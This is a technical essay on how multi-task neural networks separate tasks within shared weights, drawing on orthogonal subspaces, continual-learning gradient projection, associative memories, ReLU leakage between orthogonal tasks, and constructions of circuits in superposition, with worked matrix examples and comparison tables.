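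With a weight decay of 0.5, same-task cosines ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 and cross-task cosines from −0.17 to 0.18. Xu suggests that at this point the tasks compete for capacity. With a decay of 0.1, even same-task cosines were only 0.14 to 0.49, and Xu describes the cross-task cosines as low without giving figures. Low cross-task cosines are weak evidence of task separation here, because gradients that align so weakly within a task could not align closely with those of another task. The models at the three decays were also measured at different stages of training. Xu notes that those at 0.5 were in the middle of grokking, while those at 0.1 had fully converged, so one can't attribute the differences to weight decay alone.

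Some of the alignment at high decay may come from weight decay itself rather than from arithmetic. Once training settles, the loss gradients must balance weight decay, so both losses could favour larger weights along the same directions even if the circuits were otherwise separate. Removing the component of each gradient along the weight vector and recomputing the cosines would test this.

Later in the same paper, Xu reports a cross-task cosine of 0.15 to 0.28, without saying which models this covers. Xu considers these values low and cites them, along with the head cosines, as evidence that the tasks occupy non-overlapping subspaces. But a cosine of 0.15 is about 80 times the chance level. The two studies also look further apart than they are because they use different units. If the overlap is defined in the usual way, it averages *squared* cosines, so values of 0.06 to 0.12 correspond to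 typical cosines of 0.25 to 0.35, or angles of about 70° to 76°. In the companion study, Xu describes nearly the same range of cosines, 0.24 to 0.38, as moderate alignment. The quantities differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the same angle can evidently be described as either "nearly orthogonal" or "moderately aligned".

Xu reports that the head cosines stay below 0.08 in absolute value throughout training and that the heads end up almost exactly orthogonal in the two-task models. These cosines add little, since they don't measure how similar the directions that the heads read are.

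Xu also interprets the companion study's results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Xu writes that the trunk accommodates several circuits "via geometric separation rather than superposition", but elsewhere describes several programs implemented "via overlapping parameter directions rather than disjoint modules". The first statement is based on the heads and the gradients, and the second on the few trajectory directions that restore all the operations at once. None of these directly measures the trunk's activations, so neither statement establishes how separate the tasks are there.

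### Tasks that the input selects

Most other measurements of task separation concern selected tasks, where the network does only one thing at a time. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison between networks and brains. In one context, people judged pictures of trees by how leafy the trees were, and in the other by how branchy they were. Networks that learned the same task from small initial weights placed the two features on orthogonal axes and compressed whichever feature didn't matter in the current context. Networks that started from large weights kept a higher-dimensional mixture. Brain scans of the participants showed patterns in parietal and prefrontal regions that resembled those of the networks with small initial weights. So tasks can have orthogonal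 representations even if the network doesn't perform them at the same time, and the initial weights influence whether they do.

Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state forward as they process a sequence, partly separate tasks and partly share computation between them. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks like those used in neuroscience experiments, with an extra input indicating the current task. Units formed clusters that were active in particular groups of tasks, and silencing a cluster mainly hurt the tasks that used it. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied a related set of tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They found that tasks requiring the same kind of step, such as remembering an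 angle, reused the same pattern of activity over time. In networks whose units could only have positive activations, clusters of units implemented these patterns, and removing a cluster caused failures specific to its pattern. Such networks therefore often separate steps that several tasks share, rather than whole tasks.

The vision model of Metz and colleagues, whose tasks are also selected, is a more extreme case of sharing. A linear classifier could tell from the model's representation of an image which of the four tasks it belonged to, with 99.9% accuracy. Classification was just as accurate for the pretrained model before it learned the four tasks together, so the multi-task training didn't create the separation. The separation probably reflects visual differences between the tasks' images, such as photographs of faces and chairs.

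For each task, Metz and colleagues took the principal components that explain 99% of the variation, and found that the largest principal angle between any two tasks' subspaces was below 0.001. Such subspaces are practically identical, or one contains the other. This could happen trivially if 99% of the variation takes up nearly all of the 1,568 dimensions, because a subspace that fills the whole space contains every other. They also found that 100 components from one task are enough for the others, with a loss of less than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is more convincing, but random projections to 100 dimensions also preserve distances fairly well. Comparing the components with a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the result is due to shared features.

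### Why parallel tasks might separate more

Huang and Hahn offer an explanation that implies parallel and selected tasks would behave differently. Two features that never occur together can share directions with little interference, because the network never has to separate a mixture of them. Features that do occur together interfere if they share directions, so training favors making them orthogonal. In their toy model, at most one feature per group is active at a time. Training made features from different groups orthogonal, while features in the same group overlapped, so that each group of 20 fitted into five dimensions.

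In Xu's models, every input has one sum and one product. Different values of the sum never occur together, so by this account they can share a small subspace, and likewise for the product. The sum and the product always occur together, so their two subspaces should be close to orthogonal. This reason for orthogonality doesn't apply when only one task is selected for each input, which fits the shared features in the vision model. But co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation, because the networks of Flesch and colleagues used orthogonal axes even though only one feature mattered at a time.

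The measurements in language models concern pieces of information within one task. When Huang and Hahn applied their unsupervised method to GPT-2 Small, the concentration score for the identity of the previous word or word fragment was about 0.9 however they adjusted for the subspaces' sizes and variances. For the position and the name of a sentence's subject, both measured in the same later layer, the score ranged from 0.38 to 0.79 depending on the adjustment. They regard scores above 0.6 as satisfactory. These variables resemble parallel tasks in that a single sentence carries several of them at once. In larger models with about two billion parameters, the same method found separate subspaces for using facts stated in the prompt and facts learned in training. That is closer to a separation of tasks, although the model may draw on both sources for the same answer.

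*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) uses parallel tasks with some deliberate sharing, which should make measurements of their separation easier to interpret. Each network receives two binary numbers, a and b, and must output several results at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and, by default, a(a + b). The last equals a² + ab, so a network can build it from two of the other results. A useful measure of separation should detect that reuse. If a(a + b) scores as separate from a² and ab as it does from b², either the network computes it another way or the measure fails to detect the reuse.

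## Why one weight matrix can serve separate tasks

A single matrix can keep two tasks perfectly separate even though both depend on every one of its entries, and it needs no nonlinearity or other matrices to do so. This explains most of the separability paradox without the "holographic encoding principle" that Xu proposes. Under that principle, no single matrix or low-rank component holds the information for a task, which emerges only from the interaction of all the parameters.

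### Tasks that read different directions

The simplest case is a pair of selected tasks, where each input belongs either to task A or to task B. Let x be the activation vector that enters a matrix W. Suppose that x always lies in one subspace on A's inputs and in another on B's, and that the two subspaces are orthogonal. Let P_A be the projector onto A's subspace (the matrix that turns any vector into its projection) and P_B the projector onto B's. Any directions left over form a third subspace, with projector P_R. Adding a vector's three projections gives back the vector, so P_A + P_B + P_R is the identity matrix. Therefore

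W = W P_A + W P_B + W P_R.

On an input x from task A, P_A x equals x, while P_B x and P_R x are zero. So Wx = W P_A x, and only the first term contributes to the output. Likewise, only the second term contributes on inputs from task B. Subtracting W P_A from W therefore makes the output zero on all of A's inputs and changes nothing on B's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also relies on the fact that parameters which read only directions orthogonal to the current activations have no effect on that input.

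Each entry of W is still the sum of the matching entries in the three terms. An entry belongs to a single task only in special cases, such as when A and B use separate sets of neurons, so that both subspaces line up with the coordinate axes.

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs. Task A reads a = (1, 1)/√2 and writes (1, 0). Task B reads b = (1, −1)/√2, which is orthogonal to a, and writes (1/2, √3/2). The matrix that does A alone has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). The one that does B alone has rows (0.35, −0.35) and (0.61, −0.61). Their sum W has rows

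(1.06, 0.35) and (0.61, −0.61).

Adding a small number ε to any entry of W shifts the same coordinate of A's and B's outputs by ε/√2, though B's may shift in the opposite direction. All four entries therefore matter equally to both tasks. For example, setting the 0.35 to zero changes A's output from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0) and B's from (0.5, 0.87) to (0.75, 0.87). Even the bottom row, to which A contributes only zeros, can't be set for B alone, because its two entries must sum to zero to keep the second coordinate of A's output at zero.

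Yet the tasks come apart easily. Every entry of P_A is 1/2, so multiplying W by P_A replaces both entries in each row with their average. The top row becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the bottom row (0, 0), which is A's matrix again. Knowing the direction a is enough to recover it. (The SVD of W does not find this split, because its read directions are the two coordinate axes, which both tasks use equally.)

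These tasks are separate only in the directions they read. The directions they write are 60° apart, so projecting the outputs onto (1, 0) keeps all of A's output but also the (0.5, 0) component of B's.

The derivation also requires each task's full activation vectors, including their mean, to lie in that task's subspace. PCA usually subtracts the mean first, so two tasks can have orthogonal principal subspaces and still share a large constant vector. W then adds the same constant contribution to its output on both tasks, much as a bias term would.

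### Tasks that share every input

In Xu's models the three operations receive the same x, so the input can't keep them apart in this way. The separation has to come from what later layers do with the output Wx. Suppose that head A reads only one subspace of the output, that head B reads only another, and that these subspaces are orthogonal. If P_A and P_B now stand for the projectors onto these output subspaces, then

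W = P_A W + P_B W + P_R W.

Head A's matrix, H_A, ignores everything outside head A's subspace, so its scores are H_A W x = H_A P_A W x, where P_A projects onto that subspace. Subtracting P_A W from W makes head A's scores zero on every input and leaves head B's scores unchanged.

Suppose head A reads the output of the same two-by-two matrix W along (1, 1)/√2 and head B reads it along (1, −1)/√2. Then P_A W has two identical rows, (0.84, −0.13), and P_B W has rows (0.22, 0.48) and (−0.22, −0.48). Each entry of W is now a sum of two non-zero contributions, one per task, although the heads never interfere.

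The read-side version therefore defines a task's subspace by where the activations lie, and the write-side version defines it by the directions the task is sensitive to. Deeper in the trunk, these directions can change from input to input because of the intervening nonlinear layers.

Most matrices in a trunk receive information for several parallel tasks at once and pass it on in the same vector. For such a matrix one can project on both sides. With P for the input subspaces and Q for the output subspaces, and leaving out the remainder,

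W = Q_A W P_A + Q_B W P_B + Q_A W P_B + Q_B W P_A.

The first two terms carry each task's information forward within its own directions. Q_A W P_B carries information from B's input directions into the directions that A uses afterwards. If it is zero, no information passes from B to A in this layer. If a network computed the sum of squares from the sum and the product, terms like this would have to be large somewhere in the trunk. Measuring them would show more about how the operations depend on one another than a single overlap per layer does.

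The rank of P_A W can't exceed the dimension of A's subspace, but the ranks of different tasks' parts can add up. For example, three parts of rank 42 could sum to a matrix of rank 126. Each operation could therefore have its own low-rank part even though Xu found the trained matrices to be effectively full-rank.

### Associative memories

The read-side construction is more than fifty years old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, proposed a memory that stores pairs of vectors, a key q and the data d that go with it, by adding up the products of their entries:

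M = c (d₁q₁ᵀ + d₂q₂ᵀ + …),

where c is a constant. In the same year Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, described a network of neurons that stores patterns in a similar way. The change in each connection is proportional to the product of the activity on its two sides.

Multiplying M by the key q₁ gives

c (q₁·q₁) d₁ + c (q₂·q₁) d₂ + ….

If the keys are orthogonal, every term after the first is zero, and the memory returns d₁ up to a known factor. The two-by-two matrix above is a memory of this kind with two items, whose keys are a and b. Each item is spread across all the entries of the matrix.

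Orthogonal keys are convenient but not necessary for perfect recall. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. For the first key, Kohonen's sum then returns d₁ plus 0.6 of d₂. But the matrix d₁(1, −0.75) + d₂(0, 1.25), where each bracket is a row vector, returns both items perfectly. It works because the two keys are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. However, the first item's row vector, (1, −0.75), now depends on the second key. With orthogonal keys, one can find and change each item's part of the matrix without knowing the other keys. This matters a lot when a network learns its tasks from separate signals.

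### Gradients of separate tasks

Gradient descent also builds a matrix out of products. On a single example, the gradient with respect to W is

δxᵀ,

where δ, the back-propagated signal, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that updates to a layer are therefore built from the layer's inputs. After many steps of plain gradient descent, W is its starting value W₀ minus the learning rate times the sum of every δxᵀ along the way.

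If tasks A and B keep to orthogonal input subspaces throughout training, this sum splits into one part from each task. Let ΔW_A be the total change from A's examples. Its rows are combinations of A's inputs, so it gives zero on every input of B. Likewise, the change from B's examples gives zero on every input of A, so the restricted map W P_A equals W₀P_A + ΔW_A, which includes all of the change from training on A and none from training on B.

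Parallel tasks share the same x, so the separation must come entirely from δ. Changing W for A changes the output on that input, and B is protected only if the change lies in directions that B ignores. Just below the heads, orthogonality between the heads' row spaces guarantees this.

A task's gradient is the sum of the gradients over its examples. The dot product of A's and B's gradients is therefore the sum of (δ_i·δ′_j)(x_i·x′_j) over every pair of an A example i and a B example j. It is zero if A's inputs are all orthogonal to B's, or A's signals are all orthogonal to B's, but also if positive and negative terms cancel. Orthogonal gradients guarantee only that a very small step for A leaves B's total loss unchanged, and even then some of B's answers may get better while others get worse. Requiring ΔW_A x = 0 for every B input x is a much stronger condition, because it preserves the layer's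 output on those inputs however large the change is. Xu's companion study measures cosines between task gradients, which test the weaker condition.

Xu trained the networks with AdamW, which adds a further complication because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Suppose an input along (2, 1) gives a gradient whose rows are proportional to (2, 1). A plain gradient step would not change the output for another task whose inputs lie along (1, −2). Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each entry, so the rows become proportional to (1, 1). Their dot product with (1, −2) is −1 instead of 0, so the step changes the other task's output. Weight decay causes no such mixing, since it shrinks all terms by the same fraction. The restricted maps exist whatever the optimiser, but with Adam we can't treat each one as the sum of its own task's updates.

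### Protecting earlier tasks during training

Continual learning research applies these conditions. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to lose its ability to do the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Several methods prevent this by removing the part of each new update that would disturb the old tasks.

*Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduces orthogonal weights modification, which allows weights to change only in directions orthogonal to all earlier inputs. The researchers trained a classifier on features from a pretrained image network, using the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection one after another. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when it learned all the categories together and 4.3% when it learned them in sequence without this constraint. With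 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the figures were 93.5%, 97.5% and 35.9% respectively. Much of this accuracy depended on the pretrained features, but the results show that one set of classifier weights can hold thousands of categories learned one at a time.

Saha and colleagues extend the idea to all the trunk layers of a network. After each task, their method uses SVD on the activations entering each layer to find the few directions that account for most of their size, and stores these directions. During later training, it removes the component of every gradient along the stored directions. If the columns of M are these directions, the gradient G becomes G − GMMᵀ. They tested the method on ten versions of a digit recognition task, each with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels. Final average accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 90.7% for orthogonal weights modification and 96.7%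 for a network trained on all ten versions together.

This protection works in only one direction. Let W₁ be the matrix after the first task and ΔW everything added later. ΔW gives nearly zero on the first task's inputs, so the old outputs barely change. But W₁ need not give zero on the second task's inputs, so the second task can use, but not alter, what the network learned from the first. Removing the first task's restricted map from the final matrix would destroy performance on the first task and might well damage performance on the second. These methods therefore show that tasks can share a matrix without interference, but not that each task has its own part of the matrix.

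Free directions are also limited. After five quite different image datasets, Saha and colleagues' method had reserved 78% of the available space. *CODE-CL* (2024) describes successors to this method that relax the orthogonality requirement, for example by allowing updates within a trusted region of the reserved space.

Methods that protect input directions fail on parallel tasks, because the second task has the same inputs as the first and all their directions are already protected. Zeng and colleagues had this problem when they trained one classifier to sort the same set of faces by 40 different attributes. They added a module that receives a signal naming the attribute and rotates the features accordingly, so the classifier receives different inputs for each attribute. Its accuracy came very close to that of 40 separate classifiers. In effect, the module turns parallel tasks into selected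 ones. Xu's networks can't do this, because they have to compute all three answers in a single pass.

Orthogonal gradient descent, by contrast, protects directions in the space of all the network's weights. The method, introduced in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar et al., 2019), stores the gradient of the correct answer's score for a sample of old examples and makes each new update orthogonal to these gradients. Since the gradients contain δ as well as x, the method could in principle protect tasks that share their inputs, though the paper's experiments used tasks with different inputs. After training on five shuffled-digit tasks in turn, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% without protection and 93.2% for a network trained on all five together.

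Some loss remains partly because the stored gradients are valid only near the weights at which they were computed, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that large steps do harm. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that the method resists forgetting in an idealised regime where the output depends linearly on the weights, but stress that departures from this regime matter in practice. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the method is also limited by storage, which grows with the number of gradients times the number of weights. For Xu's smallest model, 200 gradients would take 63 million numbers.

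Farajtabar and colleagues use gradients of the scores because loss gradients nearly vanish on examples that the network already answers well. Using score gradients would also improve Xu's task subspaces, because the thousands of pairs on which the trained network succeeds would then contribute to them.

Constraints on weights can also shape activations. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) describes a related projection that pushes recurrent networks to perform different computations in orthogonal activity subspaces.

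### Many models in one set of weights

If each task's inputs do not already occupy separate directions, one can move them there deliberately. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, give each task k a key, an invertible matrix C_k, and store all the tasks' matrices in a single sum:

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹.

Multiplying W by C_k returns W_k plus noise from the other terms. Since (WC_k)x = W(C_k x), one can apply the key to the input instead of the weights. The key then does what the context module of Zeng and colleagues does. The easiest keys to implement are random lists of signs, one for each entry of the input, so applying a key only flips the signs of some entries.

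Random keys make the tasks only nearly orthogonal. Cheung and colleagues calculate that for an input with M entries, each additional model adds noise of about 1/√M times the largest response its weights could give. Together, K − 1 independent models add roughly √((K − 1)/M) times that response. With 50 models, this factor is 0.62 for M = 128 but 0.15 for M = 2,048. The experiments fit this pattern. They trained networks on 50 shuffled-digit tasks in sequence, and with hidden layers of 2,048 units, accuracy on the first task hardly changed over the other 49. Averaged over the last ten tasks, accuracy was 97.6% with sign keys and 61.8% for an ordinary network.

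W is a sum of scrambled matrices, and without the keys, the sum doesn't determine which models went into it. For any matrix V and any key C, W equals VC⁻¹ plus some remainder. Recovering the stored models would require further assumptions, such as each stored matrix having low rank, or inputs for testing candidate keys.

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, go further and never train the weights. They give every weight in a layer the same size and a fixed random sign, then learn a mask for each task that switches off some of the connections. One network handled 2,500 shuffled-digit tasks this way. Because its weights were fixed before training began, all the information specific to a task is in that task's mask.

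The right mask can sometimes be inferred from the input. Wortsman and colleagues blend all the masks together, feed in an image, and compute which mask would most increase the output's confidence if given more influence. One such computation is often enough to identify the right task, but it still requires the stored masks and an input to try them on. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that existing methods for superposing models all need a context, a mask or some other selector. It tests whether small weight updates trained for different pretrained models can be added together without an explicit selector. The hypothesis is that each model responds mainly to its own update. If so, the rest of the model acts as the selector, because it determines the activations that the summed update receives.

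An ordinary multi-task network has no separate store of keys, but other parts can do the same job. With selected tasks, earlier layers can move each task's activations into its own subspace. With parallel tasks, each head picks out the directions it reads. The stored-model experiments are therefore a fair demonstration of what shared weights can hold, but not evidence that ordinary training arranges those weights this way.

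### What the weight values leave open

The same two-by-two matrix divides differently depending on which tasks use it.

| Tasks | A's part of W (rows) | B's part of W (rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, with inputs along (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0) | (0.35, −0.35), (0.61, −0.61) |
| Selected, with inputs along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.06, 0), (0.61, 0) | (0, 0.35), (0, −0.61) |
| Parallel, with heads that read (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0.84, −0.13), (0.84, −0.13) | (0.22, 0.48), (−0.22, −0.48) |

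In the middle row, each entry of W belongs to a single task, so one could separate the tasks by column. In the other two rows, both tasks depend on every entry. Yet the four weights are the same in all three rows, so the division into tasks depends on the activations as well as the weights.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, for models fine-tuned on different tasks and then merged by adding up their weight changes. Let τ_B be the change from fine-tuning on task B, and J(x) the gradient of the model's output with respect to all its weights on input x. For small changes, adding τ_B doesn't disturb task A if τ_B·J(x) = 0 on all of A's inputs. For a single matrix W with change ΔW_B, this becomes g·(ΔW_B x) = 0, where x is now the input to W and g is the gradient of the model's output with respect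 to Wx. The condition holds if ΔW_B maps every such x from task A to zero (separation on the read side), or if it writes only in directions that don't affect A's output (separation on the write side). ΔW_B alone isn't enough to check either one.

Liu and colleagues also look for signs of task separation in the weights. They argue that a model which assigns different features to different tasks will have orthogonal weight vectors, and they find that the angles between weight vectors in CLIP, a pretrained image model, cluster sharply around 90°. They treat this as evidence of task separation, not its cause, but the evidence is weak because the angles between random vectors with several hundred entries would also cluster there. The identity matrix also has orthogonal rows whatever tasks use it, including tasks that read the diagonals and so use every row.

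Someone with the finished network, a set of inputs and a label for each head can compute restricted maps for a linear layer directly below the heads. The final weights and the inputs together determine every activation, and the heads' weights determine what each head reads. Dividing the weights by task therefore doesn't require the training history that Xu relies on.

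## What shared neurons and limited width do to the separation

An MLP block applies a nonlinear function separately to each neuron, or entry of its hidden layer, between its two weight matrices. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the angles between subspaces unchanged, but it changes which neurons each subspace uses and therefore how the nonlinearity affects that subspace. So two tasks with exactly orthogonal subspaces can still interact if they pass through the same neurons.

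### How a nonlinearity mixes orthogonal tasks

ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons, task A's value α lies along a = (1, 1), and task B's value β lies along b = (1, −1). The hidden vector is

h = αa + βb = (α + β, α − β).

Averaging the two entries of h gives α, whatever β is, so the tasks are separate before the ReLU. With α = 1 and β = 0, h is (1, 1), the ReLU changes nothing, and the average is still 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, h is (3, −1), the ReLU turns it into (3, 0), and the average becomes 1.5. Changing β has therefore changed task A's readout, even though a and b are at right angles.

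No later layer can undo this, because α = 0 and β = 3 give (3, −3), which also becomes (3, 0), so the two cases are identical from then on. Adding neurons doesn't help by itself. If 128 neurons carry α + β and another 128 carry α − β, the averages are the same as with two neurons.

On any given input, a ReLU layer multiplies each neuron by 1 if it is active and by 0 if it isn't, so the leak from b into a is proportional to the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ over only the active neurons. Orthogonality guarantees that the sum over *all* neurons is zero. For the leak to be zero whichever neurons are active, every product must be zero, so no neuron can carry both tasks. In the example, the products are 1 and −1, which cancel when both neurons are active but not when only one is.

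Tasks can share neurons safely as long as those neurons never switch on or off. Here the readout of α is exact whenever β lies between −α and α. But a layer whose neurons never switch is linear, so an MLP block can compute more than weighted sums only if some of its neurons switch.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses GELU in a trunk the same size as Xu's smallest. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With GELU and α = 1, A's readout is 0.84 for β = 0, 0.87 for β = 0.5 and 1.42 for β = 2. The leak is small when β is small, but it is not exactly zero over any range of β.

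Normalisation also lets B affect A's component, because each module in these trunks first rescales its incoming vector to a standard size. If a and b have the same length, A's component becomes α/√(α² + β²), ignoring a constant factor and the subtraction of the mean. With α = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.45 as β rises from 0 to 2.

### Separate neurons or separate directions

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, distinguish two kinds of modularity. In *explicit* modularity, different groups of neurons serve different tasks. In *implicit* modularity, the tasks use orthogonal subspaces, which may share neurons. Explicit modularity implies implicit modularity, because vectors that are non-zero on different neurons are orthogonal. The converse is false, since a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are orthogonal but use the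 same two neurons. Only explicit modularity rules out leaks between tasks through shared neurons.

Johnston and Fusi studied selected tasks, in which a context signal determines the right response. Separate groups of neurons emerged without any constraint on the wiring, but only when the network's input was low-dimensional. A plausible reason is that a high-dimensional input already contains combinations of context and stimulus, so a linear readout can handle every context without specialised neurons. In a later version of the study, *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), they also examine when implicit modules appear.

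In selected tasks, but not parallel ones, a context signal can separate neurons by switching some of them off. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes ReLU networks in which one group of neurons is active only in context A and another only in context B. If training adjusts all the weights, these two groups become selective for what matters in their context, while a group that serves neither task shrinks. If the output weights start large, training effectively changes only those weights, and the hidden neurons keep roughly their initial mixture.

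The choice of nonlinearity also affects how many neurons specialise. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks with either softplus, whose output is always positive, or tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. They compared two tasks with no computation in common. One required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Based on how much each neuron's activity varied during each task, they classed 74% of neurons as specialised in the softplus network and 30% in the tanh network.

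They also searched for two parts of the activation space such that ablating each part harms one task and spares the other. Their score rises with damage to the intended task and falls with damage to the other.

| How they divided the activation space | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By orthogonal directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

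Even a search for a better assignment of neurons reached a score of only 0.08 in the tanh network, so its modularity is almost entirely implicit. The tanh network's best score is below the softplus network's worst, as expected if shared neurons leak. Small differences in the table mean little. The last row also allows every set of orthogonal directions, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from the fitting procedure, which trains each part to be sufficient for its task and doesn't optimise the score directly.

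Saha, Bergen and Khosla report similar separations in pretrained models, between content and style in images and between syntax and meaning in sentences. This evidence is weaker because they evaluated those subspaces by checking which examples were nearest neighbours in each, not by ablating them and measuring the model's performance.

Positive activations seem to favour explicit modularity more generally, as in the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which the best non-negative, energy-efficient network gives each variable its own neurons. These conditions concern the range of combinations the variables take, rather than their statistical independence.

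A simple case suggests why the range matters. Suppose x and y each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron encoding x alone needs 1 added to its activity to keep it non-negative. A neuron encoding x + y needs 2 added if x and y can both reach −1 together, but less if they never do. Mixing the variables therefore takes more energy when the extreme combinations occur. This theory is closer to parallel tasks than the context experiments are, because all its variables are present at once.

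### When tasks need more directions than the layer has

Orthogonal subspaces also need enough room. Suppose T tasks each use k directions in a layer of width d. The sum of their projectors has trace Tk (the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries), and the squared entries of any d × d matrix with that trace add up to at least (Tk)²/d. For this particular matrix, the squared entries also add up to Tk + T(T − 1)k times the average overlap. Therefore

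average overlap ≥ (Tk/d − 1)/(T − 1).

Three tasks with 64 directions each in a layer of width 128 must have an average overlap of at least 0.25.

A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than a layer has dimensions, in directions that are not all orthogonal. For example, three features can share a plane, with 120° between any two. If only the first is active, with value 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative values. If two features are active with value 1, the dot product for each falls to 0.5. If all three are, the vectors cancel and every dot product is 0. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at the same time.

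### Many circuits in one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend this idea from features to whole circuits. They combine T small networks into one large network that performs all their tasks, provided that only a few of the small networks receive a non-zero input at a time. Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. Each neuron in a small network is assigned about log M of the M neurons in a layer of the large network, so every neuron in that layer serves many small networks.

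The large input matrix is a sum with one term per small network. Each term reads that network's subspace, applies its input weights and copies the results to the neurons assigned to it. For each small network, the output matrix averages the copies, applies the network's output weights and writes the result back into the same subspace.

Because the random subspaces overlap slightly, a small network with no input still picks up some activity from the others. A large neuron can also take the wrong value when two of the small networks that share it are active together, but averaging over the copies mostly corrects this. Bushnaq and Mendel estimated that fitting T small networks of n parameters each, with k active at once, takes about kTn parameters in the large network, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the number of weights, not the number of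 neurons.

That post now carries a note that some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors grow too quickly over many layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects the construction. It drops the residual stream and embeds T circuits, each a small MLP of width d, in a large MLP of width D. At most z circuits are active at a time, and together they have more neurons than the large layer, so Td > D. From the second layer on, the large weight matrix is

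W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T,

where wₜ is the weight matrix of circuit t, Uₜ reads that circuit's activations from the previous large layer, and Eₜ writes its results to the next. Each Eₜ copies every small neuron onto several large ones, and the matching Uₜ averages over the copies. Small neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron, and those from the same circuit share none. The assignment is reshuffled at each layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

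Errors arise in two steps. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, with a size of about √(zd/D) relative to the signal. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights pass this leak back to the active ones, which multiplies it by √(Td/D). The noise in an active circuit is then about

√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

The second factor includes all T circuits, because an inactive circuit's activations are zero but its weights remain in W. For example, with 2,000 circuits of width 10 in a layer of width 10,000, two of them active, the leak into inactive circuits is 0.045 and the noise in active circuits at the second layer is 0.063, leaving aside constant factors. After l layers, the noise is √(l − 1) times its second-layer value.

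Without correction, errors would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) at every layer. The construction prevents this by assuming that small disturbances leave an inactive circuit's neurons below zero, so ReLU removes the disturbances.

Keeping the error small for every circuit and every input limits T to about D²/(z²d²), again ignoring logarithmic factors. A layer can store the activations of far more circuits than it can compute, because the limit for storage alone grows exponentially with D. In the example above, circuits with 200,000 weights per layer occupy a matrix with 100 million entries.

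When Td exceeds D and every circuit needs all d of its directions, the circuits' subspaces can't all be linearly independent. The projections from the linear account then no longer separate tasks exactly, because no projection can keep one circuit's input and remove all the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains that parameter decomposition allows for this by using more rank-one parts than a matrix has rows or columns.

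*Circuits in Superposition 2* also tentatively predicts that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that passes a signal also passes noise. This arrangement falls between explicit and implicit modularity, since each circuit has its own set of neurons but the sets overlap.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded weights that rotate many two-dimensional inputs. A comment on the post reports that the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. Superposition requires Td > D, which makes T(d/D)² greater than d/D, so both conditions can hold only if the large layer is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

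### How capacity grows with width

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct networks that emulate logic circuits wider than the networks themselves, using extra layers to correct errors. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that computing m′ features, such as logical operations on pairs of inputs, takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters.

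For a layer of width n, and leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, the results compare as follows.

| Work | What it counts | Capacity | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | Width of a sparse logic circuit | n^1.5 | Construction, for any polynomial depth |
| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | Small circuits of width d, with z active | n²/(z²d²) | Construction with estimated errors |
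| Adler and Shavit | Computed features | n²/log n | Upper limit |

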